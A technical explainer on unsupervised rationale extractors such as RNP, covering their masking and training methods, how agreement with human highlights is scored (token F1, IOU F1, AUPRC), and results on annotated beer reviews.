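# How closely unsupervised rationale extractors agree with human-highlighted evidence

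## What these extractors are and what they are compared with

A rationale extractor is a text classifier built to show which part of a text it used. Its selector picks a few words or sentences from the input, and its predictor receives only that selection, called the rationale, and outputs a label. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced this design, now known as RNP, and new work still builds on it. An unsupervised extractor learns from labels alone, without being told which words are evidence. In some datasets, people have highlighted the evidence by hand, and researchers compare those highlights with what the selector picked.

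The first example in Lei and colleagues' paper is a beer review that gives five stars for look and four for smell. The review opens with a general verdict (not what the writer expected, but delicious), then describes "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" with a brilliant finish and not much carbonation, and ends with an aroma of caramel. A reader who had to justify the five stars for look would highlight the phrase about the color. The caramel aroma doesn't help explain that rating, and the opening verdict helps little. The hope is that an extractor trained only on reviews and their look ratings will also pick out the color phrase.

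### The selector, the mask and the predictor

The selector reads the whole review and gives each word a probability of selection. It then randomly draws a one or a zero for each word from these probabilities, which produces a binary mask. In the simpler version of RNP, each draw is independent. In the second version, each draw also depends on the earlier ones, which makes it easier to select whole phrases.

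The mask then multiplies the word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network. A one leaves a word's vector unchanged, and a zero replaces it with a vector of zeros. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, cite this replacement as the guarantee that only selected words contribute to the prediction. For example, if the mask has a zero at "caramel" and the reviewer had written "vinegar" instead, the predictor would have received the same input and produced the same rating, provided the mask had not changed. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls this property "certification of exclusion". Soft attention, a common alternative that spreads fractional weights over all the words, lacks this property because a word with a low weight can still change the prediction a good deal.

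The mask has to be applied before the text is encoded for the predictor. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, point out that modern text encoders give each word a vector that may carry information from every other word in the text. If the predictor used vectors from an encoder that had already processed the full review, the vector for "color" could contain information about "caramel", and deleting "caramel" afterwards would keep very little from the predictor.

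The guarantee also covers only the direct effect of unselected words on the rating. The selector reads the whole text, including "caramel", so changing an unselected word can change the selection and, through it, the rating.

### The training objective

For a review x with true rating y (rescaled to lie between 0 and 1) and a mask z, the cost in RNP is

cost(z, x, y) = (ŷ − y)² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

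where ŷ is the rating that the predictor computes from the selected words. The first term is the prediction loss; models that output classes rather than ratings generally use cross-entropy there, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gives to the correct class. The second term counts the selected words. The third counts the places where the mask switches between 0 and 1, so every separate fragment in the middle of a text adds two.

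Lei and colleagues tried values of λ₁ from 0.0002 to 0.0004 on the beer reviews and set λ₂ to twice λ₁. With λ₁ at 0.0003, the six words of the color phrase add 0.003 to the loss as one block, while six isolated words add 0.009. A prediction that misses by half a star adds 0.01. So scattered words give a lower total loss than a phrase only if they improve the prediction noticeably.

*Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) notes that without the penalties, the selector could select the entire review, and the model would then be an ordinary classifier. But none of the three terms refers to what a person would mark. Together they favor short, unbroken text from which the predictor can recover the label. Whether people highlight the same text is an empirical question.

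The mask makes training difficult because each of its entries is either 0 or 1. Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each parameter would change the loss, and a mask entry cannot change by a tiny amount. Averaging the loss over all possible masks would avoid this problem, but the average beer review has about 145 words and therefore more than 10⁴³ possible masks.

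Lei and colleagues used a sampling method in the style of REINFORCE, an algorithm from reinforcement learning. The procedure draws a few masks from the selector, computes the cost of each, and adjusts the selector so that cheap masks become likelier relative to expensive ones. It works because the gradient of the expected cost equals the expected value of

cost(z, x, y) × ∇ log p(z | x)

and an average over a few samples estimates that quantity. The predictor learns from the same samples in the ordinary way. The trouble is noise. A low cost shows that a mask as a whole did well and says little about which of its words helped. Jain and colleagues describe the method as high in variance and sensitive to its settings, and Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, found it quite unstable.

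Most later work uses a relaxation called Gumbel-softmax. For each word, the selector outputs two scores, one for selecting it and one for leaving it out. The procedure adds random noise to both scores, divides them by a number called the temperature, and converts the results into two fractions that sum to one. These fractions change smoothly with the selector's parameters, so ordinary gradients exist. As the temperature falls, the fractions approach 0 and 1. Paranjape and colleagues keep the temperature at 0.7, while Dai and Goebel lower it from 5 to 0.1 during training.

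A fractional mask lets a little of every word through to the predictor, so the exclusion guarantee doesn't hold while the mask is fractional. Dai and Goebel therefore use a "straight-through" variant, in which the predictor receives the mask rounded to zeros and ones and only the gradient calculation uses the fractions. Bastings and colleagues instead stretch a continuous distribution beyond the interval from 0 to 1 and then clip it at both ends, so that it often produces exact zeros and ones.

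### Controlling the length

The selection rate, the share of the input that the model selects, matters a great deal for any comparison with human highlights. Researchers control it in three ways.

The original method penalizes the number of selected words. Its drawback is that researchers can't know in advance what selection rate a given penalty weight λ₁ will produce, so they have to train several models and measure the rate for each.

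A target selection rate controls rationale length more directly. Jain and colleagues penalize only the part of a rationale that exceeds a chosen length. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, penalize the distance from a target rate in both directions, and Dai and Goebel do the same with a squared distance. Bastings and colleagues let the training procedure adjust the penalty's weight until the expected selection rate meets the target.

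Paranjape and colleagues derive their method, Sparse IB, from the information bottleneck, a principle on which a good intermediate representation keeps as little information as possible about the input and as much as possible about the label. Their selector works on whole sentences. It gives sentence j a selection probability θⱼ, and the loss is

loss = E[−log q(y | m ⊙ x)] + β Σⱼ KL(Bernoulli(θⱼ) ‖ Bernoulli(π))

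The first term is the cross-entropy of the predictor, averaged over masks m that the selector draws; m ⊙ x is the text after masking. The second term compares each θⱼ with a fixed prior π, the probability that an arbitrary sentence belongs in the rationale. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a yes-or-no choice it works out as

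θ log(θ/π) + (1 − θ) log((1 − θ)/(1 − π))

With π at 0.2, the prior's penalty is zero for a sentence with a selection probability of 0.2, about 0.18 for a near-certain rejection (0.01), and about 1.15 for a confident selection (0.9). This penalty alone would leave every sentence at 0.2, so only the prediction loss makes the probabilities differ between sentences. Paranjape and colleagues fix β at 1. At test time they rank the sentences by θⱼ and keep the top fraction π of each text.

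Sparse IB's baselines were two BERT-based versions of the older methods: Sparse Norm, which penalizes every selected sentence, and Sparse Norm-C, which penalizes only the excess over π. Sparse IB stayed closer to π on MultiRC, a set of reading-comprehension passages. With π at 25 percent, it selected 26 percent of the sentences on average, while Sparse Norm-C selected 11 percent. On movie reviews, where π was 40 percent, Sparse IB selected 42 percent and Sparse Norm-C 38 percent.

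### The ERASER benchmark

Early studies of rationales used different datasets and scores, which made their results hard to compare. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) put seven English datasets with human highlights into one format and proposed common scores for them. The seven include e-SNLI (pairs of short sentences), MultiRC and a set of movie reviews, but not the beer reviews. Documents average 16 tokens in e-SNLI (a token is roughly a word or a punctuation mark), 303 in MultiRC, 774 in the movie reviews and 4,761 in a set of articles on medical trials, which has the longest documents of the seven.

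DeYoung and colleagues also reimplemented RNP as a baseline. For these three datasets, the selector and the predictor each consist of BERT, a pretrained text encoder, with a recurrent network on top. They trained both jointly with REINFORCE. The length penalty has a weight of 0.01 and the penalty on breaks has twice that, in line with the original ratio. One version adds the human highlights to the training loss. The other, marked "(u)" in their results, learns from labels alone, so it is the only unsupervised extractor of the two. They offered their baselines as a starting point for others and report a single pair of penalty weights for texts of such different lengths. A poor score for this model may therefore reflect the settings as much as the RNP design.

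### What "unsupervised" means

These extractors are called unsupervised because no term in their training loss involves human highlights, although every training text does have a label. In their beer experiments, Lei and colleagues used star ratings as the only training signal and kept 994 reviews with sentence-by-sentence annotations as a test set.

Highlights can still influence an extractor if they are used to choose the penalty weights, the selection rate or the epoch (the pass through the training data) from which to keep the model. These choices can be made without highlights. Lei and colleagues chose the epoch by the value of the training objective on held-out reviews, without looking at annotations. Bastings and colleagues used the loss on validation data, and DeYoung and colleagues used the accuracy of the labels or a similar task score. *What to Learn, and How* (2021) reports choosing,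 from three unsupervised models with different length penalties, the one with the shortest rationales at a reasonable accuracy.

Other studies base the length on the human annotations. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) describes rationale extraction as unsupervised, yet sets the selection rate to about 15 percent because humans highlighted around 10 to 20 percent of the text in its datasets. Liu and colleagues also match the human length on hotel reviews, but use three fixed rates of 10, 20 and 30 percent on beer reviews. Even a single number per dataset matters because overlap scores are sensitive to length. A selector that marks half as many words as the annotators did cannot recover more than half of the words they highlighted.

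Paranjape and colleagues went further by tuning on IOU F1, a score for the overlap between the rationale and the human highlights. They tried values of π from 0.05 to 0.50, and note that π can also be set directly from the share of text that humans marked. For the ERASER datasets, they tuned on development data, separate from the test set. The beer reviews have highlights only in the test set, so they tuned on the test set there. Their absolute score on the beer reviews is therefore probably too high. The comparison with their own baselines is less affected, because they tuned the baselines the same way.

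So "unsupervised" can mean that no highlights influenced the model, or that thousands of highlights influenced a few settings. The second is still very different from training on highlights, but scores from the two kinds of study are not strictly comparable.

### Agreement and faithfulness

Agreement is the measured overlap between a rationale and human highlights. Many papers call it plausibility, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines more broadly as how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model did. An explanation can have either property without the other. If a classifier relied on the word "delicious" and a separate program afterwards gave the color phrase as the reason, the explanation would match the reader's highlight but be false. Liu and colleagues show a hand-picked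 case of the reverse, in which an RNP model selected only a full stop from a beer review and correctly predicted a positive rating. That rationale was faithful in the sense that the full stop was the only text the predictor had.

DeYoung and colleagues regard hard selection as faithful by construction, and for such models they report only agreement with human highlights. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that any claim of built-in interpretability needs testing. Because of how RNP is built, we know which words reached the predictor, but not why the selector chose them or how the predictor used them. Human highlights are unsuitable for finding out, because annotators mark what justifies the label to a person and have no access to the model's reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still lists validating faithfulness as an open problem.

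## How agreement with human highlights is scored

Every agreement score compares the tokens that people marked in a text with the tokens the model selected. The scores count different things, so the same rationale can get 0 on one and 0.67 on another. Suppose annotators mark tokens 5 to 11 of a 20-token beer review, a phrase about the beer's color. The model selects tokens 7, 8 and 9, along with token 15, a word about the smell.

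### Token precision, recall and F1

Let M be the set of marked tokens and Z the set of selected tokens, with |Z| for the number of tokens in Z and Z ∩ M for the tokens in both. Then

precision = |Z ∩ M| / |Z|

recall = |Z ∩ M| / |M|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 |Z ∩ M| / (|Z| + |M|)

Annotators marked three of the four tokens the model selected, so precision is 0.75. The model selected three of the seven tokens they marked, so recall is 0.43. Token F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, here 6/11 or 0.55. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower value than the ordinary average (0.59) is, so a high score on one measure can't fully make up for a low score on the other.

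The last form of F1 uses only counts. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) point out in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that it remains defined when the two sets have nothing in common, while the harmonic mean does not. F1 is then 0, which can mean that the model selected the wrong tokens or that it selected none. Only the selection rate distinguishes these two failures.

Token F1 also doesn't measure whether the selected tokens are adjacent. If the model had selected tokens 5, 8, 11 and 15, the score would still be 0.55, although a reader would see four isolated words instead of a short phrase and one separate word. Every token has the same weight, so missing "a" lowers the score as much as missing "ruby".

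### IOU F1

To take phrases into account, DeYoung and colleagues borrowed a measure from computer vision called intersection over union (IOU). It compares two spans, which are unbroken runs of tokens:

IOU(a, b) = |a ∩ b| / |a ∪ b|

The denominator is the number of tokens in at least one of the spans. In the beer review, the selected span 7–9 shares three tokens with the human span 5–11, and together they cover seven, so their IOU is 0.43. Token 15 is a span of its own with an IOU of 0.

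A selected span counts as a match if its IOU with some human span exceeds a threshold. Span precision is the share of selected spans that match, span recall is the share of human spans that have a match, and IOU F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. At a threshold of 0.5, no span in the example matches, so IOU F1 is 0. At a threshold of 0.1, the span 7–9 matches the only human span. The other selected span still has no match, so precision is 0.5, recall is 1, and IOU F1 is 0.67.

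DeYoung and colleagues chose partial matching because exact matching is too harsh: it rejects a span over one extra token, even though that token usually doesn't change the meaning. But a threshold can make the score jump. If the model had also selected token 10, the IOU of its main span would rise to 0.57, and that one token would raise IOU F1 at the 0.5 threshold from 0 to 0.67. A one-token gap can also reduce the score to 0. If the model selected only tokens 5 to 7 and 9 to 11, it would have six of the seven marked tokens and a token F1 of 0.92, but IOU F1 at 0.5 would be 0 because each half has an IOU of only 0.43.

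At a threshold of 0.1, a small overlap is enough for a match. A model that selected every other token of the phrase (5, 7, 9 and 11) would produce four one-word spans, each with an IOU of 0.14. All four would match, giving a perfect IOU F1 of 1. With a low threshold, the score also depends on how matches are counted. Above 0.5, two separate selected spans can't both match the same human span, since each would have to cover more than half of it. At 0.1 they can, so a scorer that counted all four matches toward recall would count the one human span four times.

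### AUPRC

Token F1 and IOU F1 both need a definite selection. Many explanation methods produce something else, a score for every token, such as an attention weight. For these, DeYoung and colleagues use the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC. The procedure ranks the tokens by score, cuts the ranking after the first token, then after the second, and so on, and computes precision and recall at each cut. Here is the calculation for a text of five tokens, two of which people marked:

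| Rank | Score | Marked by people | Precision at this cut | Recall at this cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.7 | no | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.6 | yes | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.3 | no | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.1 | no | 0.40 | 1.00 |

A common way to compute the area multiplies each gain in recall by the precision at that point:

AUPRC ≈ Σₖ (recallₖ − recallₖ₋₁) × precisionₖ

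Recall rises by 0.5 at rank 1 and by 0.5 at rank 3, so the area is 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.83. This version is called average precision. The scoring code of ferret, an open-source library for evaluating explanations, joins the points with straight lines instead, which would give 0.79 for the same ranking.

For a random ranking, the expected area is roughly h, the fraction of tokens that people marked. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* gives this baseline for classifiers in general, as the number of positives divided by the total number of cases. The estimate is close for long texts but too low for short ones. With two marked tokens out of five, h is 0.40, but the mean average precision over all possible orderings is 0.59. With seven out of 20, h is 0.35 and the mean is 0.44. The mean is higher than h because a marked token sometimes lands at the top by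 luck, where it adds a lot to the area. This probably explains most of the gap in DeYoung and colleagues' results on the short sentence pairs of e-SNLI, where random scores reach an AUPRC of 0.357 although people marked only about 26 percent of the tokens.

AUPRC suits token scores, but token F1 and IOU F1 are better for hard selections because AUPRC depends only on the order of the tokens. If all five scores in the table were divided by ten, the area would stay at 0.83, but a selector that keeps tokens with a probability above 0.5 would select nothing. For an RNP model, a good ordering of tokens that never reached the predictor would also raise AUPRC. Computing AUPRC from the finished mask doesn't help, because a mask of ones and zeros has only one real cut and the rest of the curve depends on how the software fills it in. For the four tokens selected from the beer review, average precision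 is 0.52, while the straight-line method gives 0.69.

### Chance, the whole text and the ceiling

A token F1 of 0.55 is hard to judge on its own. Three reference points help, and all of them follow from the count form of F1. Let n be the number of tokens in the text, s = |Z|/n the selection rate, h = |M|/n the marked share, and o the share of the text that is both selected and marked. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by n gives

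F1 = 2o / (s + h)

Suppose first that the model selects at random. Each selected token has probability h of being a marked one, so the expected overlap is o = sh and

F1 (random) ≈ 2sh / (s + h)

Lipton and colleagues derive the same result in terms of counts. The result is exact for a single text if the number of selected tokens is fixed, and approximate if each token is selected independently at random. Random selection also has an expected precision of h, however much it selects, and an expected recall of s. These values are the baselines for studies that report only precision or only recall.

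If the model highlights everything, then s = 1 and o = h, so

F1 (everything) = 2h / (1 + h)

Selecting the whole text gives an F1 of 0.18 when people marked a tenth of it and 0.67 when they marked half. Lipton and colleagues prove that the expected F1 of a selection made without information about the text keeps rising as the selection grows, so an uninformed selector gets its best expected score by selecting everything. They consider this undesirable when the items to be found are rare, as highlighted words usually are.

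Finally, the overlap can't be larger than the selection or the highlight, whichever is smaller:

F1 (ceiling) = 2 min(s, h) / (s + h)

A model that selects exactly as many tokens as the annotators marked could score 1. One that selects half or twice as many can score at most 0.67, even if it chooses the best possible tokens.

In the beer review, s is 0.20 and h is 0.35. Four random tokens would score about 0.25, and the best four would score 0.73. The model scores 0.55, well above chance for a selection of that length. But highlighting all 20 tokens gives a precision of 0.35, a recall of 1 and a token F1 of 0.52, so by this score the model is barely better than a method that selects every token.

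The random floor is for a selection of the same length, so comparing a model's F1 with it tests whether the model chose its tokens well. Comparing the F1 with the whole-text score tests whether the model did better than it would have by selecting everything. A short rationale can fail the second test and still be good. If s is below h², even a selection made up entirely of marked tokens scores lower than the whole text. When h is 0.35, that limit is about 12 percent, so selecting two marked tokens out of 20 would score 0.44, compared with 0.52 for the whole text.

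IOU F1 depends on how the marked and selected tokens are grouped, so it has no formulas this simple. Selecting every token in the beer review produces one 20-token span with an IOU of 0.35. IOU F1 is therefore 0 at the 0.5 threshold and 1 at the 0.1 threshold. In a long text with short highlights, one span covering everything would score 0 at both thresholds.

### Different scores under the same name

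Published papers use both thresholds. DeYoung and colleagues set 0.5 for ERASER, and *EvalxNLP* (2025), a framework for comparing explanation methods, uses the same value. Paranjape and colleagues use the definition in ERASER's scoring code with a threshold of 0.1. Both sets of results are labeled IOU F1, and they cover some of the same datasets.

Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, drop the threshold, so a near miss earns partial credit instead of none. They compute precision by averaging each selected span's best IOU with any human span, and recall by averaging each human span's best IOU with any selected span. In the beer review, precision is the mean of 0.43 and 0, or 0.21, recall is 0.43, and F1 is 0.29. In another 2025 paper, *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, Brinner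 and Zarrieß count a human span as found if a predicted span has an IOU above 0.5 with it, so even results from one research group can use different definitions.

Other definitions don't use spans. Ferret computes a single IOU between all the selected tokens and all the marked tokens, which is 3/8 in the example. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate speech detection, uses the same IOU to define IoU-F1 as 2·IOU/(1 + IOU). On any single text, this is algebraically identical to token F1.

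The table applies all five rules to the beer review. For Brinner and Zarrieß it shows the score of one fixed selection.

| Scoring rule | Tokens 7–9 and 15 | All 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Spans match above 0.5 (DeYoung and colleagues, *EvalxNLP*) | 0 | 0 |
| Spans match above 0.1 (Paranjape and colleagues) | 0.67 | 1 |
| Average of the best IOUs (Brinner and Zarrieß) | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| One IOU for the whole selection (ferret) | 0.38 | 0.35 |
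| 2·IOU/(1 + IOU) for the whole selection (*Disagreeing Rationales*) | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The rules don't even agree on whether the model did better than highlighting everything.

Brinner and Zarrieß use a variant of token F1. Their models give each token a score, and the researchers select the top 5 percent of tokens, the top 10 percent, and so on up to 95 percent, then report the average F1 of these 19 selections. This removes the need to choose a length, but it changes the scale. For a text with h at 0.35, like the beer review, a random ranking averages 0.37 and a perfect ranking only 0.70, because most of the 19 selections are much too short or much too long. A value of 0.55 on this scale is about halfway between chance and perfect, and the whole-text score of 0.52 is no longer the right comparison.

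Brinner and Zarrieß also report a version that selects the highest-scoring tokens in each text, taking as many as the annotators marked. Because s then equals h, precision, recall and F1 are all equal, the ceiling is 1, and a random ranking scores h on average. This makes the result much easier to interpret. However, this version uses the number of highlighted tokens in each test text, which an unsupervised extractor wouldn't have, so it measures how well the model ranks tokens but not how well it determines how many to select.

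The two versions give noticeably different scores. One of Brinner and Zarrieß's datasets contains scientific abstracts on invasion biology, with human highlights. On this dataset, a model they trained on such highlights scores 0.41 when they average over the 19 selections and 0.51 when they supply the human length. The same change lowers the score of a random ranking from 0.26 to 0.22.

### Averaging over many texts

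To score a whole dataset, a scorer can compute F1 for each text and take the mean, or pool the tokens of all the texts and compute F1 once. Pooling gives long texts and long highlights more influence. Suppose a second beer review has 200 tokens, of which people marked 40 and the model selected 20, with two in common. Its F1 is 0.07. The mean over the two reviews is 0.31, while the pooled score is 2 × 5 / (24 + 47), or 0.14. Ferret's code, which cites ERASER's scoring script as its basis, can calculate both and returns the mean unless the user asks for pooling.

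One can also average precision and recall over the texts first and compute F1 from the averages. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) shows that the two calculations can differ by as much as 0.5 when averaging over classes. The same arithmetic applies to texts. For example, two texts might each have 100 tokens, ten of them marked. If the model selects one marked token in the first text and every token in the second, precision and recall are 1 and 0.1 in the first and 0.1 and 1 in the second. F1 is 0.18 for each text, so the mean F1 is also 0.18, but F1 computed from the averages is 0.55.

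The effect appears in real data. DeYoung and colleagues compared individual annotators with the majority vote on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. Mean precision was 0.647 and mean recall was 0.726, but mean F1 was 0.617, lower than both. Computing F1 from the published mean precision and recall would give 0.68.

Averaging also affects the reference points. The formula 2h/(1 + h) flattens out as h grows, so applying it to a dataset's average marked share overestimates the mean score over texts. For example, if two equally long texts have 10 percent and 60 percent marked, highlighting everything scores 0.18 and 0.75, which average to 0.47. Applying the formula to the mean share of 35 percent gives 0.52, which is the correct figure for pooled scores.

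### Whole sentences and single tokens

RNP selects individual tokens, while Sparse IB selects whole sentences. Human highlights are whole sentences in most ERASER datasets but can be shorter spans in the movie reviews. All the scores above can still be computed when the units differ, because a selected sentence is also a set of tokens.

The mismatch can lower the score a lot. If annotators marked a 20-word sentence and a token-level selector picked only the three words in it that determine the label, its precision is 1, its recall is 0.15 and its token F1 is 0.26. A sentence-level selector that picked the same sentence would have an F1 of 1, though both models found the same piece of evidence. If annotators had marked only the three words, the sentence-level selector would have an F1 of 0.26. Its IOU with the human span would be 0.15, which counts as a match at a threshold of 0.1 but not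 at 0.5.

The IOU F1 expected by chance also depends on whether tokens or whole sentences are selected. Randomly chosen tokens mostly form one-word fragments that hardly overlap with a human phrase. On the invasion biology abstracts, random rankings score 0.003 on Brinner and Zarrieß's version of IOU F1 with the human length supplied. Randomly chosen sentences score far higher when the highlights are also whole sentences, because each correct guess matches a human span in full. An IOU F1 of 0.2 would be strong evidence of agreement for a token-level selector, but could be chance for a selector that picks a fifth of the sentences in a text where people marked a fifth.

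## Beer reviews

Nearly all research on rationale extraction uses one collection of beer reviews, according to Liu and colleagues. The reviews come from BeerAdvocate, a website where drinkers describe and rate beers. Stanford University's *Web data* page lists 1,586,259 of them, written by 33,387 users between January 1998 and November 2011. Each review has separate ratings for appearance, aroma, palate (how the beer feels in the mouth), taste and overall impression. The median review is 126 words long.

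### Labels that mark a topic

In 2012, Julian McAuley, Jure Leskovec and Dan Jurafsky supplied human annotations for 994 of the reviews. Each sentence has one or more labels for the aspects it covers. To test an extractor that predicts the appearance rating, researchers treat every word in the sentences labeled for appearance as a human highlight.

These labels mark what a sentence is about, not whether it is evidence for the rating. A sentence that only reports that a beer pours a hazy orange counts as much as one that praises the color. A general verdict such as "delicious" doesn't count toward appearance, even if the reviewer's enthusiasm also raised the appearance rating. A high agreement score on beer reviews therefore shows that the selector stays on topic, but not that it found the words that express the opinion.

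Sentence labels also lower the scores of short phrases. In Lei and colleagues' first example, the six-word color phrase is part of a sentence of 25 tokens, counting punctuation. If annotators labeled this sentence as appearance, the phrase would have a token F1 of 0.39, although Lei and colleagues present it as the right rationale. They acknowledge the mismatch between selected words and labeled sentences. They chose these reviews because the reviews leave little ambiguity about what counts as a rationale.

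The annotated reviews are also nearly all favorable. Most later studies turn the ratings into two classes, with three stars or more as positive and two stars or fewer as negative, and drop the reviews in between. Liu and colleagues count 923 positive and 13 negative reviews in the annotated set for appearance, 848 and 29 for aroma, and 785 and 20 for palate. Agreement scores on this data therefore measure agreement almost entirely on positive reviews. Label accuracy is also hard to interpret, since a predictor that always answered "positive" would be right 98.6% of the time on appearance.

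### Less correlated training data

People who like a beer tend to give it high ratings for everything. Lei and colleagues found an average correlation of 63.5% between pairs of ratings, with a maximum of 79.1% between taste and the overall score. This is a problem for an extractor that learns only from ratings. If beers that look good usually smell good too, a sentence about smell helps predict the appearance rating, and the training loss has no term that penalizes the selector for choosing a sentence about the wrong aspect.

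Lei and colleagues built a separate training set for each aspect. They fitted a linear regression that predicts an aspect's rating from the other four ratings, then picked the reviews with the largest prediction errors. They kept adding reviews until the correlation within the selected set rose sharply. For example, if a reviewer gave five stars for appearance and two for everything else, the regression would predict a low appearance rating, and the large error would put the review in the appearance set. Such a review probably contains no praise for the smell that could explain the five stars for appearance.

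Each of the resulting sets has about 80,000 to 90,000 reviews, roughly 5% of the collection, and Lei and colleagues used 10,000 of them for development. The procedure uses only the ratings, so the extractors remain unsupervised. The procedure didn't work well enough for taste, which still had a correlation of more than 50% with the overall score, so beer results usually cover three aspects.

Researchers use both the original reviews and the less correlated sets, and scores from the two aren't interchangeable. Unless noted otherwise, the scores below come from the less correlated sets.

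The data are no longer publicly available. Stanford withdrew them at BeerAdvocate's request, according to a notice on its page. Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023), in *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, describe the beer data as "no longer in use" and propose a replacement built from movie reviews. But researchers who already had copies kept using them, and new beer results appeared in 2025. Liu and colleagues tell readers to ask McAuley and his coauthors for permission. The limited access makes it harder for outsiders to check the published scores.

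### The 2016 results

Lei and colleagues measured precision, the percentage of selected words that lie in sentences about the right aspect. They compared two versions of RNP with a support vector machine (SVM) and a neural network with soft attention. The SVM is a linear classifier that learns a fixed weight for every word and two-word phrase, and they selected the phrases with the highest weights. For the neural network, they selected the words with the highest attention weights. They adjusted all four methods to select similar amounts of text.

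| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNP, each choice depends on earlier ones | 96.3 (14% selected) | 95.1 (7%) | 80.2 (7%) |
| RNP, independent choices | 94.8 (13%) | 93.8 (7%) | 79.3 (7%) |
| Soft attention | 80.6 (13%) | 88.4 (7%) | 65.3 (7%) |
| SVM | 38.3 (13%) | 21.6 (7%) | 24.9 (7%) |
| Random words | about 18.5 | about 15.6 | about 12.4 |

The last row gives the share of the text that annotators marked, which equals the expected precision of a random selection. This share is approximate here because it comes from Liu and colleagues' dataset statistics, which leave out reviews with middling ratings.

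RNP's precision is five to six times what chance would give. The SVM's is at most about twice chance, probably because its weights don't depend on context. A word like "nice" has the same weight in a sentence about smell as in one about color. Attention does much better than the SVM, but 19.4% of the words it selects for appearance are off topic, compared with 3.7% for RNP.

On the smell aspect, both versions of RNP selected poor rationales in the first epochs. They reached high precision against the sentences that people had labeled only after several more epochs of training on ratings alone.

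Precision doesn't measure how much of the marked text the selector missed. The average annotated review has about 23 tokens on appearance. A selector that picked only the word "color" from each appearance passage could have a precision of 100%, but its recall would be about 4% and its token F1 about 8%. Shorter selections can also have higher precision because they can leave out the doubtful words that longer ones have to include.

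Recall can be estimated from the published figures by multiplying precision by the share of text the model selected, then dividing by the share people marked. For the better version of RNP, this gives about 73% on appearance, 43% on smell and 45% on palate, with F1 scores of about 83, 59 and 58. Precision was nearly the same on smell as on appearance, but recall was much lower on smell because the model selected only 7% of the text, while people had marked about 16%.

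### F1 at three lengths

Liu and colleagues report precision, recall and F1 at selection rates near 10, 20 and 30%. Their selector and predictor use gated recurrent units (GRUs), small recurrent networks that read a text one word at a time. They tested RNP and folded rationalization (FR), a 2022 variant in which the selector and predictor share one encoder. They also tested both methods with a correction that finds uninformative text the predictor has learned to rely on and trains the predictor to ignore it.

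To compare these scores with chance and with the highest possible F1, we need the marked share h. It follows from the published numbers. Precision divided by recall equals the number of marked tokens divided by the number of selected ones, so

h = S × precision / recall

where S is the selection rate. For RNP on appearance at the lowest rate, this is 10.1 × 69.3 / 37.6, or 18.6%. The other two rates give 18.5%. The same calculation gives about 15.5% for aroma and 12.4% for palate, in line with the dataset statistics. The close match at all three lengths suggests that the scores pool the tokens of all reviews, in which case the formulas for chance and the ceiling apply directly.

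The table shows token F1 on a scale from 0 to 100. Chance and ceiling are for RNP's exact selection rate in each row.

| Aspect and approximate rate | Chance | Ceiling | RNP | RNP, corrected | FR | FR, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance, 10% | 13 | 71 | 48.8 | 57.8 | 50.8 | 57.7 |
| Appearance, 20% | 19 | 97 | 72.1 | 76.2 | 80.2 | 82.7 |
| Appearance, 30% | 23 | 76 | 65.7 | 73.3 | 72.3 | 74.6 |
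| Aroma, 10% | 12 | 78 | 63.7 | 66.6 | 64.2 | 66.9 |
| Aroma, 20% | 18 | 86 | 49.8 | 54.5 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
| Aroma, 30% | 21 | 67 | 52.0 | 57.0 | 53.2 | 55.1 |
| Palate, 10% | 11 | 86 | 58.7 | 62.0 | 60.2 | 62.6 |
| Palate, 20% | 15 | 76 | 58.8 | 59.7 | 51.7 | 53.7 |
| Palate, 30% | 18 | 58 | 41.5 | 43.7 | 40.1 | 44.2 |

Every model scores far above chance and also beats highlighting the whole review, which would score about 31 on appearance, 27 on aroma and 22 on palate.

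RNP's F1 of 48.8 on appearance is 69% of the ceiling of 71, the best possible score for a selection of that length. Its precision is also 69%, because F1 divided by its ceiling equals precision when a selection is shorter than the highlights. When the selection is longer, the ratio equals recall. At 30%, RNP's appearance score of 65.7 is 87% of the ceiling, because it selected 87% of the marked words and lost points only for the extra text it had to select.

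Much of the variation down each column therefore comes from selection length. Palate scores fall at 30% for every model because people marked only 12.4% of the text, so most of a 30% selection must fall outside what they marked. But length can't explain RNP's drop on aroma from 63.7 at 10% to 49.8 at 20%, since the highest possible score rises between those two rates. The 20% model selected twice as much text, but the share of the review that was both selected and marked grew only from 8.1% to 9.0%. FR scored 69.4 at the same length, so better selections were possible.

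The correction raises the score in all 18 comparisons, by 0.9 to 9.0 points. Some of this gain may also come from selecting more text. On palate at 10%, RNP's score rises from 58.7 to 62.0, but the corrected model selects 10.9% of the text instead of 9.3%, and its precision falls from 68.6 to 66.3. The gain on appearance at 10% is more convincing, since precision rises from 69.3 to 78.3 with only slightly more text selected.

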